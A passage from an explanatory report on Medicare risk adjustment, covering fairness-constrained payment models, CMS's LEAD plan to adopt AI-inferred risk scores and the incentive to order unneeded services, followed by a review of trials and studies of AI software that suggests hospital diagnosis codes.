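minimise the sum of (actual cost − predicted cost)²

on the condition that, in each group, the average of (predicted cost − actual cost) equals the target. Further conditions keep total spending the same and forbid negative weights for diagnoses. Race is not an input, so two people with the same diagnoses, age, sex and county bring the same payment. The regression meets the targets by raising the weights of conditions that are more common in the minority groups and lowering others.

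The alternative, post-processing, keeps the weights unchanged and adds a fixed amount for each member of a minority group. To balance the total, it subtracts a fixed amount, about $68 a year, for each white beneficiary. An analyst could apply it to Franklin's predictions without retraining the model. But it requires data on each person's race, and Medicare's race data are partly estimates from another algorithm.

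Both methods lowered R² by less than 0.1 percentage points from 12.7% and raised the average error of $8,359 by at most $21. The loss of accuracy looks small partly because very expensive patients dominate R², so moving a few hundred dollars for 11% of the sample barely affects it. Franklin's better predictions for low-cost patients barely affect it for the same reason. Constrained regression generally directed more money than post-processing to members in poorer counties. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, warns that changing the algorithm alone cannot eliminate health disparities.

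Another weakness of all these models is that their label is spending in traditional Medicare, but they are used to set payments for people in private plans. Carlin, Feldman and Jung (2026), in *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data*, kept the HCC categories but estimated new weights from private plans' records of care, applying standard prices to each service to measure how much care members used. This label reflects private-plan members more closely, but the diagnoses still come from insurers that profit by recording more of them.

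*Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* (2025) addresses that incentive by combining a reduced set of HCCs with patients' own answers about their health, which insurers cannot manipulate as easily. The researchers found that this would also modestly weaken the incentive to select healthy members. CMS instead plans to use AI to infer patients' risk in its LEAD programme.

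## The LEAD programme: Medicare's plan to move to AI-inferred risk scores by 2031

LEAD (Long-term Enhanced ACO Design) is a voluntary ten-year payment programme for groups of providers in traditional Medicare, starting on January 1, 2027. CMS will begin with HCC risk scores and plans to phase in an AI model from 2029. In 2031 it would stop using the HCC formula for the programme's elderly and disabled patients, except those with the greatest needs. CMS is still developing the model, which is meant to produce scores that are more accurate and depend less on which diagnoses doctors record.

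### Who takes part and whose score will change

An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of doctors, hospitals or other providers that takes responsibility for the cost and quality of care for a set of patients. CMS sets a benchmark, the amount it expects those patients to cost in a year, and compares it with what Medicare spends on them. LEAD offers two levels of risk (CMS, 2026). An ACO can keep up to 100% of any savings but may have to repay up to 100% of any losses at the higher level, or up to 50% of either at the lower level. According to CMS's *LEAD Model Frequently Asked Questions*, an experienced ACO normally needs at least 5,000 patients in 2027, and a newcomer needs 1,000.

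For an ACO that joins in 2027, the benchmark starts from spending in 2024 to 2026:

benchmark = (past spending / past risk score) × spending growth × current risk score

Dividing by the past risk score gives the cost of a patient of average risk. In an example from CMS's *LEAD Alignment and Financial Methodology Paper*, this amount is $1,100 a month after allowing for spending growth. Multiplying it by the average score of the ACO's patients, 1.02, gives a benchmark of $1,122. CMS's *Long-term Enhanced Accountable Care Organization Design (LEAD) Model Risk Adjustment Overview* (2026) explains that, because of the division, an ACO gains from a rise in its average score but not from a score that was already high in the earlier years. Those years stay fixed for as long as the ACO takes part, so a lasting rise in its score means a higher benchmark every year.

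ACOs can raise their scores by recording more diagnoses, so CMS limits the growth. Until at least the end of 2028, an ACO's average score for elderly and disabled patients cannot move more than 3% above or below its 2026 level. If the score rises from 1.00 to 1.05, CMS uses 1.03, and the monthly benchmark per patient is $1,133 instead of $1,155. For an ACO with 5,000 patients, this lowers the total benchmark by about $1.3 million a year.

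The AI score will apply only to the category that CMS calls Aged & Disabled. It will exclude patients with end-stage kidney disease and "High Needs" patients, although CMS may add the High Needs group later. *Risk Adjustment*, a guide by the actuarial firm Wakely, lists the ways to qualify as High Needs, which include frailty, impaired mobility and 45 or more days in a skilled nursing facility within a year. A patient can also qualify with an HCC score of 3.0, or 2.0 with two unplanned hospital admissions. Unless CMS changes these criteria, recorded diagnoses will still affect who receives an AI score after 2031.

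LEAD does not cover members of private Medicare Advantage plans, but CMS is considering changes to those plans too. In *RFI Now Open for Comments on Potential Improvements to Medicare Advantage* (2025), CMS invited ideas for either a limited test or new rules for the whole Medicare Advantage programme. One option it raised was to infer risk from patients' use of services.

### The timetable and one patient's score

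In its request for applications, CMS schedules a shadow test for 2028, when it will calculate AI scores without using them for payment. It will then blend AI scores with the existing risk scores for two years before using AI scores alone.

Suppose a woman's doctors have recorded diabetes and heart failure, but she rarely visits them. The HCC formula gives her a score of 1.50 and the AI model gives her 1.20. If a patient of average risk is expected to cost $1,100 a month, her expected cost changes as follows:

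| Year | Weight of HCC score | Weight of AI score | Blended score | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | $1,650 |
| 2029 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.40 | $1,540 |
| 2030 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.30 | $1,430 |
| 2031 onwards | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | $1,320 |

Her ACO's benchmark won't necessarily fall in the same way, because it depends on how much scores have changed since 2024–2026. Suppose an ACO's patients have an average HCC score of 1.00 and an average AI score of 0.90 in both 2024–2026 and 2029. If CMS applies the same blend to the earlier years, the benchmark stays the same. If it blends only the 2029 scores, the average falls to 0.967 and the ACO loses 3.3% of its benchmark, even though its patients are no healthier. CMS has not yet explained in the LEAD documents how it will treat the earlier scores.

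CMS makes the use of AI scores "subject to testing and validation", so a poor result could delay any step or stop the change. But it has not set a minimum standard for the model or a revised timetable in case the model falls short. Wakely says CMS may extend the phase-in.

### The case for inferring illness from care

Abe Sutton and Gabriel Drapos proposed inferred risk scores in the journal *Health Affairs Forefront* in April 2024. Sutton has since become director of the CMS Innovation Center, which runs LEAD. Drapos is an executive at Pearl Health, a company that works with ACOs and could gain or lose from the change.

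Drapos restates the argument in Pearl Health's *Cracking a $50 Billion Problem* (2026), using the example of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. If a patient sees a gastroenterologist, takes a drug that suppresses this kind of inflammation and has had a diagnostic colonoscopy, the claims Medicare already holds almost confirm the disease. The doctor therefore shouldn't have to document it again every year just to keep the patient's score up. A model could also respond to changes over time. Rising insulin doses, worsening blood sugar and a referral to a kidney specialist suggest that a diabetic patient will soon cost more, even if the recorded diagnosis stays the same.

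Drapos expects such scores to be more accurate for large groups and fairer to small organisations that cannot afford coding departments. He gives no test results to support the claim about accuracy. Franklin's results provide little evidence on this point, because that model still uses diagnosis codes.

Providers can bill for more than he assumes when he claims that nobody could inflate an inferred score without delivering care. Kornfield, Shenfeld and Emanuel (2026), in *When A Resolved Billing Scandal Becomes Embedded In New Payment Policy*, describe how Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, with no epidemic of skin ulcers to explain the increase. When CMS fitted LEAD's version of the HCC formula to 2023 spending, it removed many claims for these products, along with two other billing codes it considered highly suspect,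 so that they would not skew the weights.

Billing of this kind could distort an AI model by inflating the costs it learns to predict. It could also make patients look sicker, because the model infers illness from bills.

*Summary of Abe Sutton, Health Affairs, Medicare Reform (2024)* (2025), a machine-written digest of the 2024 article, gives the pair's response to the objection that inferred scores could encourage unnecessary care. They suggest using older data, so that a service does not raise the score immediately, or keeping the present system in traditional Medicare while testing the new one in Medicare Advantage. They also named an earlier ACO programme as a possible trial site, and LEAD likewise uses an ACO programme for its trial.

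The other objection is that the model would underestimate how sick patients are when they have received too little care, because the claims data contain little about them. The HCC formula has a similar problem, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. Sutton and Drapos propose adding broader demographic data.

Adding those data could make matters worse if the model is trained to predict spending. According to Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities*, researchers found that Medicare spent $574 less on Black beneficiaries and $1,462 less on Hispanic beneficiaries than on white ones. A model with data on ethnicity could learn these gaps and predict lower costs for those groups. To prevent this, CMS would have to aim for payments above recorded spending, as Reitsma and colleagues did when they set a target for each group.

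### Fiedler's objection and his alternative

In a January 2026 reply to CMS's questions about Medicare Advantage, Matthew Fiedler, an economist at Brookings (2026), argues that a model without diagnoses would need detailed data on patients' use of services to predict costs as well as the present formula does. He argues that insurers would then have a strong incentive to encourage whichever services raised the score. Stanford FSI's *Improving the Performance of Health Plan Payment Systems* reports that health economists had already counted extra services among the possible drawbacks of a better-fitting formula.

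A hypothetical scan shows how the incentive could work in LEAD. Suppose a patient of average risk has a benchmark of $1,100 a month, or $13,200 a year. A $300 scan raises the patient's score for the next year by 0.05, which adds $660 to the benchmark. An ACO that bears the full risk gains $360, whether or not the patient needed the scan. If one of its own practices performs the scan, that practice may also collect Medicare's fee. In general, an unnecessary service is profitable for an ACO when

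rise in score × yearly benchmark at average risk × chance that the patient stays > cost of the service

Using older data, as Sutton and Drapos suggest, changes only the third term. If 10% of patients die or leave each year and the scan affects the benchmark after two years, the expected increase is about $535, which still leaves a gain of about $235 after the cost of the scan.

ACOs have some protection against this incentive because they share the cost of the care they order, so an expensive service would rarely pay for itself. The danger is greatest for cheap services that strongly suggest disease. Prescriptions could be the cheapest, because LEAD's benchmarks cover hospital and medical services but not Medicare's separate drug benefit. A pill bought under that benefit would cost the ACO nothing, but prescribing it would raise the benchmark if the model treats it as a sign of illness.

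Fiedler acknowledges that insurers also manipulate the present system, mainly by recording more diagnoses. He suspects that this wastes fewer real resources than manipulating an inferred system would, and that it mostly does not change patients' care directly. He notes that there has been little research on how such a system would work. Still, a useless scan seems worse than a useless diagnosis code, because the patient has to undergo the scan.

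His alternative keeps diagnoses and adds a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide inappropriately. The government's formula for the individual insurance market already uses certain prescription drugs in this way, which has modestly improved its predictions.

Fiedler also suggests reinsurance, in which part of the payment depends on what very expensive patients actually cost. For example, CMS might cover 60% of a patient's spending above $100,000. If a patient cost $150,000, CMS would reimburse $30,000, and diagnoses would have to predict only the rest. Insurers would earn less from extra codes, but they would also have less reason to control spending on their most expensive patients. LEAD includes a similar optional protection, which covers a share of a patient's costs once they exceed the predicted amount by a set margin.

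LEAD will resemble the system Fiedler opposes if CMS leaves diagnoses out of the model's inputs, but it will be close to his alternative if CMS keeps them and adds a few well-chosen services. Wakely expects diagnosis codes to remain among the inputs, but CMS has not confirmed this.

*Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment and Performance Measurement* (2024), from Duke-Margolis, a health policy institute at Duke University, favours moving beyond claims altogether to the electronic health data that clinicians use in providing care. A laboratory result can show how severe a patient's kidney disease is, while a claim for the test shows only that someone ordered it. But a patient who is never tested has no result, so clinical records would not fully solve the problem of undertreatment.

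Duke-Margolis's *A Vision for Modernizing Medicare Risk Adjustment*, published in September 2026, attributes inaccurate models and excessive coding to a system built for the data and technology of twenty years ago. It calls for better prediction and a clear account of what risk adjustment should achieve.

### What CMS has published

CMS's technical answers dated August 17, 2026, give the fullest description of the model so far (CMS, 2026). The table covers these answers and the other LEAD papers on risk adjustment.

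| Subject | What CMS has announced | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The model should rely less on diagnosis coding | Which data it will use |
| Validation | Checks of accuracy, subgroups, types of provider and stability of payments | Minimum standards, results and outside review |
| Access | ACOs will see their own patients' AI scores from 2028 | Whether they will also see the model or the reasons for a score |
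| Appeals | No procedure | How an ACO could challenge a score |
| Audit | No procedure | What evidence would support a score |
| Limit on score growth | CMS may change or remove it when AI scores begin to count | The rule from 2029 |

CMS's list of planned checks is sensible because it includes systematic over- and underprediction in important groups, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The lack of any plan for audits is more worrying, because an inferred score would require a different kind of audit. Auditors can currently compare a diagnosis code with a doctor's note. If the score depends on hundreds of services, they would have to confirm that the patient received and needed them, then rerun the exact version of the model without any services that failed either test.

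Companies that sell services to ACOs have reacted mainly to the uncertainty. Everhart, of the software company Arcadia, wrote that CMS had shared very little detail about how the model would work. Pearl Health's *The LEAD RFA is Here* tells ACOs that the idea is "no longer theoretical". Wakely warns organisations with large coding programmes to plan for diminishing returns. The national provider associations do not appear to have taken a public position on the AI score.

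### What the shadow test would have to measure

The AI model should be tested against the formula it will replace. For LEAD, CMS refitted the HCC formula to diagnoses from 2022 and spending from 2023, leaving out High Needs patients. The new version puts more weight on age and sex and less on diagnoses, so it already reduces the reward for coding. If an AI model outperformed only the older Medicare Advantage formula, which was fitted to 2018 and 2019 data, the reason might be its newer data.

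CMS should also test the AI score separately from the blend. Suppose the HCC formula predicts 102% of actual costs for people with a certain disease, and the AI model predicts 85%. The blend predicts 96% in 2029 and 91% in 2030, both within the 90% to 110% range that CMS considers accurate. CMS would not notice the error until 2031, when the prediction drops to 85%.

Errors for individual patients matter less if they cancel out within each organisation. *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, Johnson's (2026) presentation to MedPAC, applies this standard to private plans and adds that risk adjustment should stay accurate when plans behave strategically. The same standard suits ACOs, but one year's results would be too noisy to judge accuracy for a small one. If costs vary as much as in Reitsma and colleagues' Medicare sample, chance alone would typically move the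 average cost in an ACO with 1,000 patients by about $550, or 4% of a $13,200 benchmark. CMS would therefore have to pool results from similar ACOs, such as rural ones or those with many poor patients.

To detect undertreatment, CMS needs a measure of health that does not depend on how much care people receive, and patients' own reports could provide one. *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment* acknowledges sampling error and missing replies but does not treat these problems as reasons to rule surveys out. If two groups report equally poor health and the model gives one of them much lower scores, CMS should investigate before using those scores to set payments.

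CMS could also use a shadow test to measure the incentive that worries Fiedler. It could add a single scan, visit or prescription to each of thousands of real records, rerun the model and compare the rise in the benchmark with the cost of the service. If a cheap service produced a large rise, CMS would have a reason to change the model.

These checks suggest what evidence CMS should have before each increase in the AI score's weight:

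| Step | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| One third in 2029 | The AI score alone predicts costs in dollars at least as well as LEAD's HCC formula, is accurate for each major group, and does not reward cheap, unnecessary services |
| Two thirds in 2030 | Accuracy holds for 2029, and services that raise scores have not grown faster in LEAD than among similar patients elsewhere |
| Full weight from 2031 | The same results hold at two-thirds weight, and ACOs and auditors can reproduce and challenge a score |

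The schedule leaves little time to collect this evidence. CMS waits until March 31 for claims before it settles the previous year's accounts, so it will not have complete costs for 2028 when the AI score first counts in January 2029. The same gap will recur before each later step. In the meantime, CMS can test the model's predictions on older records, but this would not show how ACOs respond to the model.

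### What changes when payment depends on the score

During a shadow test, an ACO gains nothing from a higher AI score, so the test cannot show how many unnecessary services ACOs would order if higher scores raised their payments. ACOs may have this incentive even in 2028. If the model uses the previous year's care, as the present formula uses the previous year's diagnoses, services delivered in 2028 will affect payments in 2029. ACOs will also begin to receive their patients' AI scores in 2028 and can start to work out what raises them.

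Results from the first year of blending could also be falsely reassuring. The AI-inferred score has only one third of the weight in 2029, so the $300 scan from the earlier example adds $220 to the benchmark, and ordering it without need loses money. The scan adds $440 in 2030 and $660 in 2031, more than it costs. An ACO that avoided unneeded scans in 2029 could start ordering them in 2030 without any change in its motives.

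The 3% limit on score growth would restrict the damage, because an ACO at the limit gains nothing from raising its score further. CMS has a reason to consider removing the limit, since it also holds down payments to an ACO whose patients have really become sicker. But removing it in 2029 would take away a safeguard just as the new incentive begins. It would be safer to keep it until CMS has seen how ACOs respond when the AI score has most of the weight.

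CMS could learn more by assigning ACOs at random to different weights. Under the current plan, every ACO moves to the same weight in the same year, so CMS can compare them only with providers outside LEAD. Those providers did not volunteer for the programme and may differ in other ways.

Going back to the old HCC formula would also become harder with time. As diagnoses lose their effect on payment, ACOs will have less reason to record them fully, and HCC scores will become less accurate. If the AI model fails after 2031, CMS may no longer have complete records for the formula.

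## Hospital trials of software that suggests diagnosis codes

More than 30 countries pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG), according to Chen and colleagues. An admission's ICD codes largely determine its group, and each group has a fixed payment. Hospitals will therefore need diagnosis codes even if Medicare stops using them in LEAD. Some now give their coders software that reads a patient's record and suggests the codes. In two randomised trials, in Taiwan and Scandinavia, coders worked faster with such software, although in Scandinavia this was clear only for longer notes. Neither trial showed that the software made the finished coding more accurate.

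### From a discharge summary to a list of codes

Coders work mainly from the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. A woman fell and broke her right wrist, and surgeons repaired it. She also had recurrent cervical cancer, a swollen left kidney and high blood pressure. The coder has to choose the main diagnosis, here the fracture, and decide which of the other conditions to code.

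Earlier software treated coding as a classification task, calculating a separate probability for each code on a fixed list. PLM-ICD, one of the best of these systems, gives extra weight to the words in the summary that matter most for each code, then assigns every code whose probability exceeds a cut-off. It cannot assign a code that is not on its list.

A language model writes the codes as text instead. The Kaohsiung researchers started with BioMistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had adapted to medicine. They trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on discharge summaries paired with the codes that the hospital's coders had assigned. The model receives up to five sections of the summary under separate headings: discharge diagnosis, medical history, operation note, pathology report and course of treatment. It then writes the main code followed by the others,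 and each code depends on those before it:

P(codes | summary) = p(code 1 | summary) × p(code 2 | summary, code 1) × …

Suppose the model gives the wrist fracture a probability of 0.9, the cancer 0.8 once it has written the fracture code, and the kidney problem 0.7 after those two. The probability of the whole list is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Fine-tuning makes the lists that the coders wrote more probable. The model can thus learn which codes tend to appear together, but unlike a classifier, it does not directly produce a separate probability for each code. A hospital that wants calibrated probabilities has to derive and test them separately.

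Fine-tuning makes a large difference. Without it, BioMistral had an F1 score of 0.006 when Chen and colleagues tested it on 200 American admissions. The fine-tuned version scored 0.78 in Kaohsiung. The patients and the tests were different, but no plausible difference between hospitals would explain such a large gap.

### Rare codes and code-specific rules

A few codes account for most diagnoses, so software trained on past records has very few examples of the rest. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that macro-F1 was consistently lower than micro-F1 in those that reported both. Micro-F1 pools all the coding decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each code, giving every code equal weight. If software correctly codes 900 cases of high blood pressure and misses all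 100 cases of 50 rare diseases, its micro-F1 is 0.95 and its macro-F1 is 0.02.

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of records from a Boston hospital. The classifier's F1 was 0.66 for codes with more than 1,000 training examples and 0.23 for codes with 100 or fewer.

Some codes are hard to assign because of the rules attached to them. In the American version of ICD-10, the code for the woman's wrist might be S52.501A. It identifies the bone and the side of the body, and the final A means that she is still receiving active treatment. A coder would normally add one code for the fall and another for the kitchen where it happened. Doctors do not list either among the diagnoses, so software that only looks for diseases in the text will leave these codes out.

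### The Kaohsiung trial

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their software on a hospital's routine work in a 13-week randomised trial from October to December 2024, described in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*. Ten certified coders with an average of 12 years' experience took part. An eleventh, who was close to retirement, withdrew because they did not want to use the AI interface.

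Each week, a randomised schedule assigned every coder to manual coding or to suggestions from one of three models: BioMistral, PubMedGPT-2 (an older and smaller language model) or HAN (a classifier). The coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model it came from. The software timed each case from when the coding screen opened until the coder clicked "save".

Across 10,688 summaries, coders worked significantly faster with each of the three models than without AI. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. Coding by hand took an average of 22 minutes per record at another Taiwanese hospital.

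Oddly, the order of the models does not follow their accuracy. On the summaries from the trial period, BioMistral had an F1 of at least 0.75, PubMedGPT-2 had 0.53 and HAN had 0.22. Two thirds of the codes HAN predicted did not match those the coders assigned. HAN also highlighted key terms in the text, which may have helped coders read faster, but it is hard to see how such poor suggestions could have saved much time.

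Part of the saving may instead reflect when the coding took place. An even rotation through one manual and three assisted workflows would have put about 75% of summaries in the assisted groups every month. The actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Manual coding was therefore concentrated at the start of the trial and assisted coding at the end, so practice or a change in workload could have made the assisted cases look faster. Dai and colleagues interpret the rising share as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, and acknowledge that their analysis did not adjust for the week. They also treated the 10,688 cases as independent although only ten people coded them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A national change of ICD version ended the trial before the rotation was complete.

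The abstract says that the software saved time "while maintaining accuracy", but the trial's three hypotheses concerned speed and satisfaction. The accuracy figures compare each model's codes with those the coders assigned, so they measure how well the software performed, not whether coders made more or fewer mistakes when using it. They may also overstate the software's accuracy, because a wrong suggestion counts as correct if the coder accepts it. To measure the accuracy of the finished work, independent coders would have to recode a sample of manual and assisted cases without knowing which was which.

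The coders gave 1,947 satisfaction ratings and rated BioMistral highest. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied than the most senior ones. With only ten coders, this difference could easily reflect individual temperament.

### Shorter and longer notes in Scandinavia

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* describes a smaller trial with better evidence on accuracy. Seventeen nurses, doctors and professional coders in Sweden and Norway enrolled, and the researchers analysed results from the 15 who finished. Each participant coded ten longer notes, averaging 307 words, and then ten shorter ones, averaging 166. One group used a tool called Easy-ICD for the longer notes, and the other used it for the shorter ones. The tool suggested five to seven codes for each note.

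| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference in median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, longer notes | 62% | 67% | 123 seconds saved (46%) |
| Accuracy, shorter notes | 60% | 70% | 11 seconds, not significant |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to show whether the tool affects accuracy. With about 75 notes in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points. Everyone coded the longer notes first, so the tool's smaller effect on the shorter ones could be due to length, practice or fatigue.

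The task was easier than ordinary coding. All the notes came from gastrointestinal departments, and the researchers told participants to use codes for digestive diseases unless none fit. The tool covered only 415 codes. One senior coder decided the correct answers and consulted a colleague on difficult cases. The trial took place on a website rather than in a hospital, and each participant received two cinema tickets.

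Earlier studies differ on what such tools improve. The Scandinavian paper cites a Taiwanese test in which coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92 with a classifier, but they saved hardly any time. The benefit may depend on how coders use the suggestions. Coders who check them against their own reading may catch more errors, but they give up the time they would save by accepting the suggestions quickly.

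### The same software at another hospital

Dai and colleagues trained their models on Kaohsiung records from 2019–2021 and also ran them, without retraining, on records from a hospital in Taitung, on the other side of Taiwan. The table gives F1 scores for all codes. The first column shows scores on held-out Kaohsiung records from the same period.

| Model | Kaohsiung, 2019–2021 | Kaohsiung, late 2024 | Taitung, 2021–2022 |
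|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| BioMistral, discharge diagnosis only | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| BioMistral, all five sections | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The best model's F1 fell from 0.78 in the trial period to 0.64 in Taitung. There, 31% of the codes it assigned were wrong, and it missed 41% of the codes that the coders had assigned. The precision of BERT, an older language model used here as a classifier, fell from 0.875 to 0.137, so about 86% of the codes it assigned in Taitung were wrong.

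BERT's precision in Taitung was still 0.81 on the 50 most common codes, so a hospital that tested the software only on common diagnoses would have missed the failure.

Doctors at the Kaohsiung hospital put most of the diagnoses that need coding in the discharge diagnosis section, while doctors at the Taitung hospital spread the relevant facts across the summary. The patients' conditions also differed. Both hospitals use the same national template for discharge summaries, so the loss could well be greater at a hospital that does not.

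HAN's F1 score in its own hospital fell by more than half between the two periods, while BioMistral's fell very little. None of the models could produce codes that were absent from their training data, such as the one for a past COVID-19 infection. A language model can in principle write any code, but after fine-tuning it evidently produces only those it was trained on.

### How medical history leads to over-coding

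BioMistral's accuracy improved most when the researchers added the medical history to the discharge diagnosis. The history mentions many real diseases, but the coding rules allow only those that affected care during the current admission. If nurses gave the woman with the broken wrist her blood pressure tablets, a coder would record her high blood pressure, but would not record a stomach ulcer that healed ten years ago as a current disease. The history may describe both conditions in the same way, and the evidence that separates them may be in another section or missing.

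The F1 score can reward a model for ignoring the rule that a disease in a patient's history should be coded only if it affected the patient's care. Suppose a patient should have ten codes. From the discharge diagnosis alone, a model assigns eight, of which seven are right, giving an F1 score of 0.78. The history lists four more diseases, two of which affected the patient's care. If the model codes all four, its score rises to 0.82, although two of the added codes are wrong.

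| | Codes assigned | Correct | Unsupported | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge diagnosis only | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.78 |
| With every disease in the history | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.82 |

The F1 score rises even though the hospital now bills for three unsupported diagnoses instead of one, so developers who select a version by F1 will choose the one that over-codes.

Dai and colleagues warn that a model reading all the sections may take wrong codes from the history, but they did not find that this risk outweighed the benefit in their own data. In the trial period, BioMistral's precision rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81, when it read all the sections. Because that figure is an average over all codes, a separate count of wrong codes taken from the history would be a better test.

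### Which errors affect payment

The F1 score gives a missed code for a cough the same weight as a missed code for a heart attack. Chen and colleagues therefore weighted each error by the payment for the admissions in which that code usually appears. They scored their six neural networks on 19,827 American admissions from MIMIC-IV, using both American and Taiwanese payment weights. The network with the lowest F1, 0.48, had a payment-weighted error score 26.5% higher than the best network's. The networks ranked in the same order under either country's weights.

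Over-predictions were the largest category of error, at about a third of the total. These extra codes were split almost evenly between low-paying and high-paying ones, so the models were not systematically adding the codes that earn most. However, the models were trained on one hospital's codes, and software trained at a hospital that codes more aggressively would also code more aggressively.

The error score does not measure money lost. A wrong code often makes no difference to the payment because another diagnosis already places the patient in the same payment group. The researchers took 20 codes with high weights or large total exposure, removed each from the admissions where it was a secondary diagnosis, and recalculated the American payment group. Removing 14 of the codes never changed the group. Removing acute kidney failure changed it in 3.6% of 2,988 admissions.

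Chen and colleagues also simulated human review of the best model's output. The table shows how much of the payment-weighted error reviewers would remove if they corrected every mistake in the admissions they checked.

| How the hospital chooses admissions | 10% reviewed | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.0% | 20.0% | 50.1% |
| Lowest model confidence | 8.0% | 19.7% | 55.6% |
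| Highest estimated payment risk | 27.2% | 43.2% | 75.4% |

Checking the least confident cases was no better than choosing cases at random unless reviewers checked far more than a fifth of admissions. This is a problem for systems that use a confidence threshold to decide which records a person reviews. All six models were well calibrated on average, but this did not ensure that the costly errors had low confidence scores.

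The advantage of choosing by payment risk is probably smaller than it looks. The risk score is the sum over all of an admission's codes, so it tends to select patients with many diagnoses. Their records contain more errors of every kind but also take longer to check, so reviewing 20% of admissions could take much more than 20% of the work. Real reviewers also miss errors. When the simulation assumed that they failed to correct 30% of them, reviewing 20% of admissions removed 30% of the weighted error instead of 43%.

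Some hospitals treat higher payment as evidence of better coding. CHI's *Automated Medical Coding Optimization using Russell GPT and Endeavour AI* describes a pilot in Singapore in which coding time fell from 15 to 5 minutes per case. The case-mix index, the average payment weight of a hospital's patients, rose from 2.95 to 3.05, which the page presents as a sign of improved accuracy. China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan lists a higher index among the aims of its coding system. The index rises just as much when software adds a diagnosis the patient does not have as when it finds one that coders had overlooked.

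### Averages raised by easy cases

A public health network in South Australia has developed a coding tool called CODEXA, whose average score depended on the mix of patients. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* (Malycha, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool was trained on 500,000 episodes of care and had an F1 of 71% on another 50,000. Many of those were dialysis sessions, which are repeated treatments for kidney failure that the hospitals already code automatically. Without these sessions, the F1 was 58%.

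| Type of care | F1 |
|---|---|
| Dialysis units | 99.4–99.7% |
| Focused specialties such as neurology | 78.7–86.9% |
| All episodes | 71.0% |
| All episodes except dialysis | 57.9% |
| Psychiatric care and patients with several complex illnesses | 24–47% |

Opening another dialysis unit in the network would raise CODEXA's average without improving how it codes other patients. The 58% is more useful for judging whether the tool could help coders, who spend their time on the other cases. In those cases, it chose the exact main diagnosis in only 52% of episodes.

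Malycha and colleagues report these weaknesses openly, although all but one of them own shares in the company that helped develop the tool. The figures come from an internal report, and coders do not yet use CODEXA in their daily work. No trial has shown whether it would save them time.

Testing on a short list of codes can also make software look more accurate than it is. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2026), in *Symphony for Medical Coding*, point out that many researchers test on about 1,000 codes instead of the full 70,000. If the list has only one or two of the many codes for diabetes, the software cannot confuse them with the others. In the Kaohsiung trial period, BioMistral's F1 was 0.92 on the 50 most common codes and 0.78 on all codes. Edin and colleagues work for Corti, a company that sells coding software, but their argument doesn't depend on its product.

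### From chatbots to search tools and agents

In April 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York concluded that large language models were poor medical coders, according to IMO Health's *Can LLMs excel in medical coding*. General chatbots of the time could not look codes up, and they often gave the wrong code or one that did not exist. Developers have since connected newer models to search engines and coding manuals.

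Search helps most when the task is simple. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on matching 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese to primary care codes. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.43 without search results and 0.70 to 0.74 when it could choose from a list of them. The best models reached about 0.87 with the list. Always taking the first search result scored 0.80, so the search engine accounted for most of the accuracy, and GPT-4o's choices were worse than the engine's top result.

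Coding whole hospital records is much harder. Sarvari, Al-fagih and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*, tested GPT-4.1 on 958 admissions from MIMIC-IV. It produced 18% of the recorded codes without looking them up, and 21% when software matched its diagnoses to the ICD by search. The search version suggested about 143 codes per admission, while the average admission had nine. A coder would hardly save time by reading such a list. The researchers built the method for a product sold by a company that employs some of them.

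An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step, such as searching the index, opening an entry or reading a rule. Yock and colleagues compared an agent with PLM-ICD and with CodeSeeker, which also uses a language model but always follows the same sequence of steps. The systems in the last three rows of the table all use Claude Opus 4.6. "Injury" covers codes for injuries, poisonings and their external causes.

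| System | Rare codes | Common codes | Rare injury codes | Common injury codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| CodeSeeker | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agent with coding manuals | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Same model from memory | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

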